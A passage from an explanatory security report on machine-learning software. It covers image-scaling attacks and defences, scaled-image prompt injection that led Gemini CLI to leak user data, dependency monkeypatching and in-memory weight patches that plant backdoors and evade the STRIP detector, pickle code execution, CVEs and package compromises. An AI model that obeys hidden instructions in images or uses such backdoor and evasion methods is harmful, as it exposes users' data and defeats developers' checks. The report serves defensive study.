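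A developer's exposure therefore depended on which library's code the framework used to scale images. Caffe used OpenCV's bilinear method by default and TensorFlow used its own, and both were vulnerable. PyTorch used Pillow's bilinear method, which was not vulnerable. Xiao and colleagues had attacked Torch, PyTorch's predecessor, which relied on OpenCV. A developer who called Pillow directly got nearest-neighbour scaling by default, the weakest method in the table. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) also concluded that only some of the popular platforms' scaling methods were vulnerable by default.

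These versions date from 2019, and some defaults have changed since. Pillow now uses bicubic scaling unless the developer chooses another method. Torchvision now applies antialiasing by default to images stored as PyTorch arrays, blending neighbouring pixels before shrinking the image. TensorFlow's resizing function also offers antialiasing, but developers have had to switch it on.

### Defences against scaling attacks

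Quiring and colleagues recommend area averaging where its slight blurring does no harm. They tried to defeat it with two attacks they devised. Both attacks always produced the target picture, but the target was also always visible in the large picture. One was designed to alter as few pixels as possible and still had to change about half of them in most pictures.

Area averaging stops the attacker from choosing the classifier's answer but does not always restore the right one, because the altered pixels still affect the average. The researchers therefore also built a filter that runs before resizing. It finds the pixels that the resizing function will read and replaces each with the median of its neighbours. In the block with one dark pixel, that median is 200, so the filter undoes the attack. With the filter, the classifier gave the original picture's class for at least 99.6% of attack pictures,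 and its answers on ordinary pictures hardly changed. The filter took about a tenth as long to run as the classifier.

The paper claims that the filter "prevents all possible attack variants", but its tests covered attackers who try to hide a complete second picture. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2021) combines the scaling weakness with adversarial examples, which need much smaller changes, and describes two ways to get around these filters.

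A service can also try to detect the attack and reject the picture. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, report reliable detection when the attacker replaces the whole picture, even if the attacker knows about the detector. They also report strong results when the attacker changes only a small part of it.

Choosing a safe resizing method is probably the precaution with the least overhead. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* reports that antialiasing removed the threat under study and reduced performance by only a couple of per cent.

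Developers have reason to apply these defences during training too. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) shows how an attacker can use scaling to hide poisoned training data. A person looking through the BadNets training set could have noticed the yellow notes on the stop signs, but a mark hidden by a scaling attack appears only after the training program shrinks the picture. Xiao and colleagues raised the same possibility in 2019 but said they had no evidence that anyone had done it.

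### Hidden instructions for deployed AI systems

By 2025, researchers were using scaling attacks for prompt injection against AI assistants that accept pictures as well as text. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that an AI system processes so that the system follows them. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes pictures that look harmless at full size but show written instructions once the system shrinks them. The company used such a picture to extract a user's data through Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. Other systems it lists as vulnerable include Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant, Genspark and Gemini's web and programming interfaces.

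The company hid the text mainly in dark areas of the picture, according to CyberInsider's *Invisible image hack tricks AI tools into leaking sensitive user data*. It recommended limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, showing users the picture the model will receive, and asking for confirmation before any sensitive action. Asking for confirmation would help even if the hidden text got through.

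*Chameleon* (2025) describes an attack that adjusts the picture after each response from the target model. It reports that the attack succeeded in 84.5% of attempts, compared with an average of 32.1% for pictures prepared in advance. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) uses a stricter test, which excludes text that was already readable before resizing by counting an attack only if the model misses the instruction in the full-size picture and finds it in the resized one. A talk at Black Hat Europe, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), extended the idea to other steps that convert a user's input, including audio processing.

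The evidence from deployed systems consists of researchers' demonstrations, not recorded crimes. But the attackers in these demonstrations needed no access to anyone's code, and the resizing functions they used worked as their developers intended.

### How one Python package can change another

Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2025), in *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks*, show how an attacker could use one dependency to alter another package while a program runs. They also survey how open-source projects discuss security.

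Most machine-learning programs are written in Python, which lets all the packages in a program share the same memory. When a program first imports PyTorch, Python loads one copy that every other package can access. Any of these packages can then change what a name in PyTorch refers to. In the paper's simplest example, a dependency changes PyTorch's stored value of π to 3, so the main program gets 3 whenever it reads π from PyTorch.

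Importing the malicious package is enough to make the change, even if the program never calls it. The package can also be a transitive dependency that the developer has never heard of. The order of the imports makes no difference. If the malicious package comes first, it imports PyTorch itself and alters it, and Python reuses the altered copy when the main program imports PyTorch later.

If the program calls a function in the malicious package, that function can also inspect the code that called it and change the caller's temporary variables, including ones the caller never passed to it. An attacker could write either kind of change in C and distribute only the compiled version, which is harder to read.

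PyTorch's files on disk stay as its maintainers published them, so a developer who compares the installed package with the official release will find no difference.

### What the replaced functions could do

Gao and colleagues assume that the victim already watches for the usual signs of malicious software, such as unexpected network traffic. They look for changes that would not produce such signs.

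The malicious package replaces the function that runs the classifier with its own. The new function calls the original and checks whether a few chosen pixels have secret values. If they do, it returns the attacker's class. Otherwise, it returns the original function's answer. Like the ImpNet backdoor, this is an explicit rule outside the weights, so retraining would not remove it. For a language model, the package could wait until any filter on users' messages has finished, then add a hidden instruction to the text just before the model reads it.

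Suppose a developer has chosen area averaging to guard against scaling attacks. The malicious package makes the name for area averaging refer to nearest-neighbour scaling. The developer's code still specifies the safe method, but the program now reads one pixel in 16 in the example above. The attacker can then send pictures that hide other pictures. The swapped code doesn't look malicious to a conventional scanner because nearest-neighbour scaling is a normal part of the library.

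**Leaking weights through the output.** The prediction function runs in the same memory as the model's weights, so a replaced version can read them and hide them in its output. Gao and colleagues calculate how much data a model that generates pictures could hide this way. A picture of 256 by 256 pixels with three colour values per pixel has 196,608 values. Changing the lowest bit of each value can hide 196,608 bits, or 24 kilobytes, without a visible difference. A model with a billion weights of two bytes each would need about 81,000 such pictures, so stealing a large model this way would take a long time. Saving the pictures in a lossy format such as JPEG would also damage the hidden bits. A language model could print the weights as text when it receives a secret trigger.

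The paper adds that a malicious package could use the same method to switch off a service's defences against attacks on its model.

These attacks are code sketches, and the paper gives no success rates. Some of the sketches would need correcting before they worked. The backdoor sketch lists five pixel positions but only four secret values. Torchvision has no resizing method named "area" (its equivalent is "box"), and the softmax function that another sketch replaces belongs to PyTorch itself, not to torchvision's image functions. These mistakes do not affect the main point, because Python does allow one package to overwrite another's functions. But the paper's claim that a few simple tricks can bypass "all existing safeguards" goes beyond its evidence, since it reports no tests of any safeguard.

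### Proposed safeguards

Gao and colleagues suggest scanning the source code of every direct and transitive dependency for attempts to overwrite another package's functions or a caller's variables. They say packages rarely do this, so a scan should produce a manageable number of cases. People who understand both security and machine learning would then have to judge each case, because a change that looks harmless to a security engineer may weaken a model. If someone has disguised the code, the reviewer would also have to run it and watch what it does.

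Such a scan would also flag some legitimate tools, such as RNGGuard, which replaces PyTorch's random-number functions in this way. The scan would also have to cover compiled code, where overwriting is harder to recognise.

A program could check the framework while it runs by computing a digital fingerprint of each loaded function and comparing it with that of a trusted copy. Gao and colleagues consider this infeasible because the malicious package can also overwrite the checking function or the trusted fingerprints. They think using a separate program to inspect the memory would be too complicated.

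They also encourage developers of security-critical applications to move from Python to compiled languages, which offer more protection. Overwriting would then be harder but still possible, because a compiled library also normally shares memory with the program that uses it. Running an untrusted package as a separate program with its own memory would give stronger protection, but would be somewhat slower and less convenient.

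### A malicious framework and a patch in memory

*Stealthy and Flexible Trojan in Deep Learning Framework* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measures how well a related attack works. It assumes that a developer pays an outside company to host a model, and that the company runs it on a framework whose built-in functions it has altered. The trigger is a particular sequence of ordinary pictures, so a developer who tests pictures one at a time, or in a different order, would probably never set it off.

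The attack does not change the weights, and the hosting company can alter the hidden behaviour at any time. Wang and colleagues report success rates of "up to 100%" on several datasets and frameworks, with minimal loss of model performance. As with ImpNet, the high success rate follows from the design. The attacker needs more control than in Gao and colleagues' sketches, because the hosting company supplies the whole framework and the computer it runs on.

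*Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Costales, Mao and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that changes a model's weights while the model is running and leaves the framework's code unchanged. The attacker must already be able to run code on the victim's computer, with administrator rights if necessary, and must have a copy of the model. The malicious program searches the computer's memory for a short run of known weights, then overwrites some of the weights.

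Sending a complete new model to the victim's computer could attract attention, because the largest model in the experiments took up 184 megabytes. Costales and colleagues therefore looked for a small patch, in four steps:

1. Add triggered copies with the attacker's label to some training data.
2. Calculate the average gradient of the loss for every weight on the combined data. A large gradient means that changing this weight would help the model learn the trigger.
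3. In each layer, choose either the individual weights with the largest gradients or the block of neighbouring weights with the largest total.
4. Retrain only those weights and keep all the others fixed.

The experiments used four models: a detector of malicious PDF files, a reader of handwritten digits, a classifier of CIFAR-10 pictures, and a model that steered a car from photographs of the road. For the results in the table, the attacker changed a block of up to 1,000 weights in every layer. Trigger accuracy is the share of inputs with the trigger that got the attacker's intended answer. Each accuracy column gives the figure before and after the patch.

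| Model | Weights changed | Accuracy on ordinary inputs | Trigger accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDF files | Up to 4,000 of 107,400 | 96.5% → 96.5% | 54.1% → 97.0% |
| Handwritten digits | Up to 4,000 of 3.3 million | 99.2% → 99.2% | 8.9% → 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Up to 32,000 of 45.9 million | 95.0% → 93.7% | 9.9% → 98.5% |
| Steering | Up to 10,000 of 2.1 million | 98.1% → 100.0% | 33.2% → 100.0% |

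The steering results look better than they are because the researchers counted any angle within 30 degrees of the right one as correct. The model's accuracy on ordinary images rose after the patch because the model was not fully trained when the experiment began.

Much smaller patches worked in some cases. For CIFAR-10, changing 250 neighbouring weights in each of four layers, or 0.002% of the total, gave a trigger accuracy of 90.8% and reduced ordinary accuracy by four points. Choosing the blocks at random gave a lower trigger accuracy of 82.5%. With ten weights per layer, the attack on the digit reader failed, with a trigger accuracy of 24.3% and an 11-point drop in ordinary accuracy. An attacker with 1% of the training data could still make patches that met the researchers' criteria for success on three of the four models. The patch for the fourth, the PDF detector, narrowly missed the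 criteria.

Costales and colleagues also evaded STRIP, a detector that checks inputs while the model is in use. STRIP blends each input with other pictures and flags it if the model's confidence stays unusually high, which suggests that a trigger is controlling the answer. The researchers added terms to the loss that kept confidence in its normal range. With this change, trigger accuracy on the digit reader was 95.2% and ordinary accuracy fell by about two points. They built working malicious software for TensorFlow but did not report testing it against security software a company might run.

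### What an attacker who can already run code gains

An attacker with administrator rights can copy files, steal passwords or shut the computer down without altering the model. Altering it is useful only to an attacker who wants a particular wrong decision, such as a PDF detector letting one harmful file through. Even that attacker could instead change the answer after the model produces it, which takes a single line of code and no retraining.

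Costales and colleagues argue for changing a model's weights instead of adding malicious code, because altered weights are harder to interpret. An investigator can eventually work out what malicious code does, but nobody can reliably determine the purpose of a set of altered weights. The victim might know that something had changed without knowing which inputs to distrust. The researchers also argue that malicious code often exposes the attack by crashing the system, while changing a number in a model cannot cause a crash.

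The second argument is weaker, because the attack still needs an ordinary malicious program to search another program's memory and write to it, and that program can crash or set off security software. The first argument matters less if the victim has kept the original model file. Comparing the file with the weights in memory would show exactly which weights had changed, and restarting the program from the file would remove the patch.

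A malicious dependency already runs inside the victim's program, so it needs no administrator rights and does not have to break into another program's memory. If the computer blocks outside connections, the attacker's most useful option may be to change the model's answers or hide data in them.

If malicious code changes a model's weights before the developer saves and publishes them, the backdoor will reach computers that the attacker has never entered. The patch that Costales and colleagues tested exists only in memory, and a replaced prediction function works only where the malicious package is installed. Neither would spread with the model file unless the attacker also altered what the program saves.

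## Vulnerabilities found in published libraries and model code

Most of the experiments described so far assume the attacker has already changed a library or can run code on the victim's computer. An accidental flaw in a published library can give an attacker that access. Security researchers refer to such flaws by CVE numbers, from a public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

### Flaws in early frameworks

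*Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2017) examined TensorFlow 1.2.1, Caffe 1.0, Torch7 and the packages that their sample applications needed. TensorFlow had more than 887,000 lines of code and used 97 Python modules. Caffe had about 127,000 lines but relied on 137 other libraries.

The researchers worked mainly by fuzzing and found several dozen flaws, 15 of which received CVE numbers. Eleven of the 15 were in OpenCV, a computer-vision library that Caffe and Torch used to read images. The other four were in NumPy, in a Python module for sound files, and in two libraries for less common image formats, so none of the 15 was in the frameworks' own code.

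The paper describes three possible effects of the flaws: the program crashes or hangs, an attacker takes over the computer, or the model classifies an input wrongly. It lists a crash or hang as the threat for 12 of the 15 flaws. For example, a NumPy function that adds values around the edge of an array ran forever if the array was empty. The researchers made a sound file that used this flaw to hang a TensorFlow program for classifying city noises. Both a takeover and a wrong classification can start with a mistake in how a program handles memory.

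### How a picture file can change a classification

OpenCV is largely written in C++, where a program sets aside a block of memory, called a buffer, for each piece of data. If the programmer forgets to check the data's size, the program can write past the end of the buffer and overwrite whatever is stored there.

A BMP picture with few colours contains a palette, a list of up to 256 colours at 4 bytes each. OpenCV set aside 1,024 bytes for the palette but took the number of colours from the file without checking it. If that number was 1,000, OpenCV would copy 4,000 bytes, and the last 2,976 would overwrite other data. Xiao and colleagues used this flaw to take over Caffe's sample image classifier, which opened a remote command line when it read their picture.

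Another flaw in the same decoder affected where it wrote the pixels. For pictures stored from the bottom row up, the decoder calculated its starting point from the picture's height and did not check that the result was inside the buffer. Suppose the buffer starts at address 10,000, each row takes 100 bytes, and the weights of the network's last layer start at address 50,000. A height of 401 makes the decoder start writing at

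10,000 + (401 − 1) × 100 = 50,000

and the picture's pixels replace the weights. The attacker chose those pixels, so the attacker also chose the new weights. In practice this is harder, because operating systems place data at unpredictable addresses.

Xiao and colleagues suggested that an attacker could overwrite the classification result, or divert the program so that it skips or reorders the model's steps. They demonstrated the hang and the takeover but not a changed classification. Overwriting the result would be difficult to time, because the decoder runs before the network, which would normally replace the overwritten result. Weights or the list of class names would be better targets, since the program keeps using them for later pictures. OpenCV's developers fixed the flaw by rejecting pictures above a maximum size.

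A classifier that reads image files from the internet is more exposed to attack than one connected directly to a camera, though an attacker might still tamper with the camera or its connection to a server.

### What advisory counts measure

Software projects publish security advisories when they confirm vulnerabilities. In early 2021, TensorFlow's security page listed six advisories from 2018, two from 2019 and 34 from 2020, according to Lohn. The increase in 2020 could have happened without the code getting worse, because the count also depends on what share of the flaws researchers find. For example, if a library has 200 undiscovered flaws at the start of each year, and researchers find 1% of them in one year and 17% in the next, the number of advisories rises from 2 to 34.

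*PyTorch ExecuTorch Security Assessment* (Cygan, Vandevanter and Dahlgren, 2026) reports 42 findings, eight of them high-severity, from an audit of ExecuTorch, the part of PyTorch that runs models on phones and other small devices. The audit took nine engineer-weeks. The auditors' fuzzing produced 23 of the findings, even though the project already had a large test suite and did its own fuzzing. The auditors could not cover all the code and were convinced that more high-severity flaws remained.

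The result also depended on the auditors' search rules. Semgrep, which searches source code for risky patterns, found nothing in ExecuTorch with its existing rules. After the auditors wrote five rules based on flaws they had already found, it identified 26 more places with similar problems.

TensorFlow's counts leave out flaws in its dependencies, such as the 2019 NumPy flaw that Lohn cites, which had a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. The 15 flaws from the 2017 study would also be missing from the frameworks' own lists because they were in dependencies.

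Flaws that only change a model's answers are also less likely to appear on such lists. Fuzzing is good at finding inputs that make a program crash or hang, but a wrong term in a loss function causes neither. Xiao and colleagues add that common fuzzing tools look for inputs that make a program take a new path through its code. A neural network follows the same path for nearly all pictures, so these tools are less useful for finding errors there.

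### How a saved model can run code

A developer can avoid strangers' pictures and still be at risk from a stranger's model. Python follows the instructions in a pickle file using a stack, a pile of values in which the last one added is the first one removed. Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024), in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, explain how an attacker can misuse this. Loading a harmless file with one array of weights works roughly as follows:

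1. An instruction names a function that builds arrays. Python finds the function and puts it on the stack.
2. More instructions put the function's inputs on the stack, in this case the size of the array and the numbers in it.
3. An instruction called REDUCE takes the function and its inputs off the stack, runs the function and puts the finished array on the stack.
4. An instruction called STOP ends the process, and the program receives the array.

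Pickle does not restrict which function the file can name in step 1. An attacker can name a function that passes commands to the operating system and supply a command as its input. Python then calls that function in step 3. The rest of the file can rebuild a genuine model, so the classifier works as expected and the developer has no reason to be suspicious.

The command runs while the file is loading, before the developer has tested the model. Because the attacker's code runs inside the developer's program, it could also replace PyTorch's prediction function, as in the attack Gao and colleagues describe, and change the answers of other models the program uses.

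### Model files on Hugging Face

Casey and colleagues measured how common risky formats were on Hugging Face in March 2024. They examined the 4,023 most downloaded model repositories, which contained 22,834 model files, and classed 59% of the files as unsafe. The table shows the main formats, all of which can store weights, and omits 12 files in two rare formats.

| Format | Files | What else it can store | How a file could run code |
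|---|---|---|---|
| safetensors | 9,368 | Neither architecture nor training state | It contains no instructions to run |
| PyTorch's own format | 8,058 | Architecture and training state | Through pickle, on loading |
| NumPy | 2,357 | Neither | The study did not test an attack |
| ONNX | 1,919 | Architecture | If the user also runs code hidden in the file's notes |
| HDF5, used by Keras | 581 | Architecture and training state | Through a layer that can contain any function |
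| Plain pickle | 539 | Architecture and training state | On loading |

The 59% figure probably overstates the danger. The researchers hid code in the descriptive notes of a file in ONNX, an exchange format that works with many frameworks, but the victim also had to run a separate command to execute it. An attacker would have to persuade the victim that the model needed this step. Pickle-based formats, which need no such step, made up about 38% of the total.

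The researchers then added harmless test code to copies of 10,528 of the files and ran it successfully in 96% of cases. Most failures happened because a library the model needed was missing. The experiment confirms that the formats allow the attack, but does not show how many of the original files were malicious.

Researchers loaded 12,973 files in an isolated environment and recorded what each one did. Fourteen were malicious, or about one in 930. Nine of these gave someone else remote control of the computer. Of the other five, three opened a web browser, one listed the files in a folder and one printed a message, so their creators may only have been testing the method.

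None of the 14 was reported to change a model's answers. But the researchers looked mainly for network connections and system commands, so they could have missed code that only altered weights. Hugging Face's own scanner flagged 38% of the files in formats the study called unsafe. The scanner looked only for pickle, but it also missed 3,160 files in PyTorch's own format.

### Flaws in PyTorch's restricted loading mode

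On 18 April 2025, PyTorch disclosed that a malicious file could run code even when loaded in the library's restricted "weights only" mode. In its advisory, PyTorch credited Ji'an Zhou with finding the flaw, CVE-2025-32434, and noted that its documentation had described the mode as safe. Developers who had chosen the mode as a precaution were still exposed.

*CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in the OSV database of open-source vulnerabilities, rates the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10. The flaw affected version 2.5.1 and earlier, and version 2.6.0 fixed it.

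The mode seems to have failed because it did not cover every kind of file. PyTorch can also load TorchScript files, which contain a model in a form that runs without Python. According to Conference Intel's *Unveiling the Hidden Perils of the TorchScript Engine in PyTorch*, a machine-written summary of a 2025 conference talk, PyTorch handled these files with separate code that had more than 2,000 built-in operations. Two of them could read or write files on the computer. The summary also says that some projects required an old version of PyTorch, so their users remained exposed long after the fix. A machine-written summary is weak evidence for these details, but the advisory confirms the flaw.

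A second flaw in the same mode followed in January 2026. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) describes how a malicious file could corrupt the computer's memory and possibly run code. Version 2.10.0 fixed the flaw. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, listed no known exploitation at the end of that month.

### Model descriptions that libraries ran as code

NVIDIA's NeMo, Salesforce's Uni2TS and Apple's FlexTok had a similar weakness in how they read a model's metadata, the descriptive information that comes with the weights. These libraries used the metadata to decide which software components to create, and an attacker could put code there that would run when the library loaded the model.

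The security company Palo Alto Networks found the flaws in April 2025 and published them in January 2026. TechRadar's *Python libraries used in top AI and ML tools hacked* reports severity scores of 7.8 for NeMo and 9.8 for Uni2TS. All three developers had released fixes by the end of July 2025. According to the article, Palo Alto Networks knew of no attacks using these flaws as of December 2025, although the headline contains the word "hacked".

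### What safer formats remove and what they leave

A safetensors file contains a number giving the length of a text description, then the description, then the weights. It can't name a function and make Python run it, so it lacks the weakness that makes pickle dangerous. Trail of Bits' *SafeTensors* (2023) records that the company spent two weeks reviewing the format's security for EleutherAI, a research organisation.

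The format cannot store the architecture or the state of an unfinished training run, and Casey and colleagues point out that some developers therefore still need another format. Those who have to use pickle can restrict it to a list of permitted functions, which is also the idea behind PyTorch's restricted mode.

Safetensors also does not protect against a backdoor in the weights. A model trained with BadNets would give the same wrong answers after being saved in this format, because the file would store the backdoored weights unchanged. The file does not contain the architecture code, so a developer who downloads weights in this format may still copy that code from a stranger's repository.

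An ONNX file includes the model's architecture as a graph of operations, so an attacker can put a backdoor in the graph. Childress and colleagues mention *ShadowLogic*, a demonstration in which such a backdoor still worked after the model had been fully retrained on ImageNet. A file with this kind of backdoor can load without running any code that a security scanner would flag as malicious.

The program that reads a model file can also have flaws, whatever the file's format. ExecuTorch's model files do not use pickle, but Cygan and colleagues found that a malicious file could corrupt memory and might allow an attacker to run code. The most common mistake was integer overflow, where the result of a calculation is too large for the space the program has reserved for it.

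Suppose a program stores sums in a space that can only hold numbers from 0 to 255, and starts again at 0 after 255. It wants to read 100 bytes starting at position 200 in a buffer of 250 bytes. The correct end position is 300, but the program gets

200 + 100 − 256 = 44

44 is less than 250, so the safety check passes and the program reads past the end of the buffer. Real programs use much larger limits, but an attacker can put equally large numbers in a model file.

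In another part of ExecuTorch, a comparison was reversed, so a check accepted buffers that were too small. One of the project's developer tools also still used pickle. The auditors advised developers not to load models from untrusted sources with ExecuTorch until its checks had improved. They suggested writing the next generation of the library in a language such as Rust, in which a program stops instead of writing outside a buffer.

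### The audit of YOLOv7

In *YOLOv7 Threat Model and Code Review*, Crighton, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) looked beyond the framework and audited the code of a particular model. YOLOv7, whose code comes from researchers at Academia Sinica in Taiwan, finds and labels objects in pictures. The team first listed possible attacks on the system, then examined the most exposed parts of the code. Each stage took two engineer-weeks.

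The auditors reported 12 findings: five of high severity, two medium, four low and one informational. All five high-severity flaws could let an attacker run code on the user's computer, though the auditors rated them difficult to exploit. Two arose because the program built system commands from unchecked text. Another was the use of pickle for saved models.

The remaining two concerned the description of the model's architecture. YOLOv7 reads this description from a text file that lists the layers, and it used a Python function that runs text as code. Someone who altered the file could therefore add their own commands. Pretrained models, which contain a copy of the description, had the same weakness. A user is less likely to notice a change there.

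Some malformed images would also make the program divide by zero and halt, which would matter in a self-driving car. The project's instructions had users download the training images over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the same network could replace some of them and train the model to make mistakes of the attacker's choice. The project had no automated tests of its code.

The finding most relevant to hidden changes in a model was that tracing, a way of converting a PyTorch model for use in other programs, can change the model's behaviour. PyTorch runs the model once on an example input and records the operations it performs. If the model's operations depend on the input, the recording contains only the ones used for the example.

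Suppose a model doubles the brightness of every pixel only if a picture is too dark. If a developer traces the model with a bright picture, the recording will not include the doubling step. The converted model will then process dark pictures without brightening them and may misclassify them.

YOLOv7 had several places where tracing could go wrong. Trail of Bits' summary of its audit, *Assessing the security posture of a widely used vision model* (2023), reports that the auditors generated an input for which the model gave different outputs before and after tracing. YOLOv7 also saved and reloaded its models before tracing them, which could hide PyTorch's warnings about tracing errors.

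Crighton and colleagues warned that an attacker could publish a model that behaves badly only after conversion. They did not build one, but Chen and colleagues later demonstrated a similar attack through deep-learning compilers. For the long term, the audit recommended replacing tracing with PyTorch's newer compilation method. The newer method avoids the missing-step problem, but PyTorch's compiler is one of those Chen and colleagues used to activate hidden backdoors.

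The auditors lacked the time to compare all the model's components with the published research, so they could have missed an error or a backdoor in the architecture. They also stressed that YOLOv7 was an academic prototype that other people had adopted for commercial use. The maintainers did not respond to several messages, and the flaws were still unfixed when Trail of Bits published its summary in November 2023.

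### Which flaws could alter a model

Most of these flaws would first give an attacker control of a program or computer, and changing the model would take a further step. A few could affect the model's answers directly.

| Flaw | Immediate effect | Possible effect on the model's answers | What researchers demonstrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless loop in NumPy | Program hangs | None, apart from giving no answer | Hang |
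| OpenCV palette flaw | Attacker controls the computer | Attacker can then alter the model | Takeover |
| OpenCV pixel-position flaw | Pixels overwrite other data | Direct, if they overwrite weights or results | No changed classification |
| Malicious pickle file | Attacker's code runs | Attacker can then alter the model | Code execution |
| ExecuTorch memory flaws | Data overwritten, possible code execution | Direct or after a takeover | Memory errors, but no changed answers |
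| YOLOv7's unencrypted download | Attacker replaces training pictures | Direct, through training | No attack |
| YOLOv7's use of tracing | Converted model differs from the original | Direct | Different outputs for one input |

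## Recorded compromises of machine-learning packages

An attacker can compromise a library without finding a flaw in its code by changing the copy that users install. Between December 2022 and October 2026, attackers did this at least five times to packages that machine-learning developers use. Maintainers and security companies examined the added code and found instructions for taking passwords, files or computing power.

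### A false copy of a compiler

PyTorch releases an experimental build every night so people can try changes early. In 2022 the Linux version needed torchtriton, PyTorch's packaged copy of Triton, a compiler that produces code for graphics processors. PyTorch kept this package on its own index rather than on PyPI. Someone registered the same name on PyPI and uploaded a copy with extra code in it. When both indexes had a package with that name, Python's installer, pip, installed the one from PyPI, so people who followed PyTorch's instructions received the altered copy. Security researchers call this kind of attack dependency confusion.

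PyTorch reported that the false torchtriton package reached people who installed a nightly build on Linux with pip between 25 and 30 December 2022. PyTorch learned of it on the afternoon of 30 December, withdrew the affected builds, renamed its own package and put a dummy package on PyPI to prevent a repeat of the attack. The stable releases, which most people use, did not need torchtriton. Infosecurity Magazine reported more than 2,300 downloads in a week. The malicious code probably ran on fewer computers than that, because it started only when a program imported Triton, which PyTorch did not do by default.

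The code collected the user's name, environment variables (settings that often include passwords), the keys for logging in to other computers, and the first 1,000 files in the home folder. It sent this data out disguised as DNS queries, which computers use to look up website addresses and most networks let through. Wiz's *PyTorch-nightly torchtriton dependency compromise* (2022) reports that the uploader denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data.

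PyTorch's description of the program covers only reading and uploading, so there is no sign that it altered a model. It could not have stolen most models, because it skipped files of about 100 kilobytes or more, and the weights of a ResNet18 classifier take up about 47 megabytes. But the false package had replaced part of a deep-learning compiler, which is where ImpNet adds its backdoor. The package's author could have changed the code that Triton produced.

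### Attacks through the build system

Large projects usually use an automated system, often GitHub Actions, to test each proposed change, build the package and upload it. Anyone who controls that system can alter a release without changing the public source code.

In 2023 security researchers Adnan Khan and John Stawinski showed that an outsider could take over PyTorch's build system. By default, GitHub required maintainers to approve automated tests only for a person's first contribution. The researchers corrected a small error in PyTorch's files, and once a maintainer had accepted the correction, their next proposal ran without approval. It ran on a computer that PyTorch reused between jobs, so they could stay on it and collect access keys from later jobs. They could have used these keys to replace PyTorch's releases, but they reported the problem to Meta and published their account in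 January 2024. This was a demonstration on the real project rather than a recorded attack.

Criminals used a similar route in December 2024 to attack Ultralytics, which publishes a widely used family of YOLO vision models. The YOLOv7 code that Trail of Bits audited comes from a different group. Schneier on Security's *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack* (2024) reports that the Ultralytics package had been downloaded almost 60 million times and that the weakness in its build system was already known. The weakness allowed script injection, in which an attacker writes a command where the system expects ordinary text, such as the title of a proposed change.

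PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) reports that the attacker then planted files in the build system's cache, which keeps material from earlier runs to save time. The project's own build packed the malicious code into versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42. A few days later the attacker uploaded versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 directly, using an old PyPI token (a long password that lets a program publish packages) that nobody had cancelled.

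According to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024), the first malicious version was available for about 12 hours, the second for one hour and the third for about eight. The project released the second three and a half hours after the first was removed, while the build system was still producing infected packages. In total, users could download a malicious version for at least 21 hours.

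The payload was XMRig, a program that mines cryptocurrency for the attacker on the victim's computer. Users noticed it quickly. Gooding (2024), in *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning*, recounts that one user reported a difference between the code on PyPI and the code on GitHub, and another reported that the processor was running at 100%. Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024), in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*, also describe a mining program. The Ultralytics package also contains the code that trains YOLO models, including their loss functions. An attacker who could add a mining program to the release could have edited that code too.

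### Stolen publishing tokens

LiteLLM is a library that lets a program use language models from many companies through one interface. In March 2026 attackers compromised it through Trivy, a program that scans software for security problems. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes how the attackers redirected Trivy's version labels on GitHub to a malicious release. Five days later LiteLLM's build system fetched Trivy without specifying a version, and the scanner stole the token used to publish LiteLLM on PyPI.

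Dholakia and Jaff (2026) gave the company's explanation in *Security Townhall Updates*. Every step of the build ran in one shared environment where the publishing tokens were permanently stored, so a security scan could read passwords that only the release step needed. The attackers published versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 on 24 March. The company found no malicious code in the main branch of its source.

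Dholakia and Jaff say the packages were live for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with the first user complaint after 1 hour and 19 minutes. PyPI's figure is probably more accurate, since PyPI runs the index and quarantined the packages. PyPI counts more than 119,000 downloads. *LiteLLM Hack* (2026), on Simon Willison's Weblog, reports 46,996, but that covers only 46 minutes.

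PyPI also worked out why so many people got the malicious versions. Users normally install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, or about 1,700 times a minute. Over 152 minutes that makes

1,700 × 152 = 258,400

installations, and 119,000 is 46% of them. Nearly half of all installations therefore took whatever version was newest. Many of these were automated systems, and one computer can install a package several times, so the number of victims was smaller.

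The malware in LiteLLM collected passwords, cloud keys and files and sent them to the attackers. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* reports that a bug made the malware start endless copies of itself, and the resulting crashes led to its discovery. LiteLLM does not train models, so it has no weights to poison, but it handles the messages sent to a language model and the answers returned, and code inside it could change either. None of the accounts describes the malware doing so.

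The next target, PyTorch Lightning, is more directly involved in training. It supplies the training loop that developers would otherwise write around PyTorch, so its code handles the data, the loss and the weights. According to Hopper's (2026) *Lightning PyPI compromise import time supply chain attack*, it averages 311,000 downloads a day. On 30 April 2026, someone published malicious versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 of the "lightning" package. They appeared 13 minutes apart, according to Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published*.

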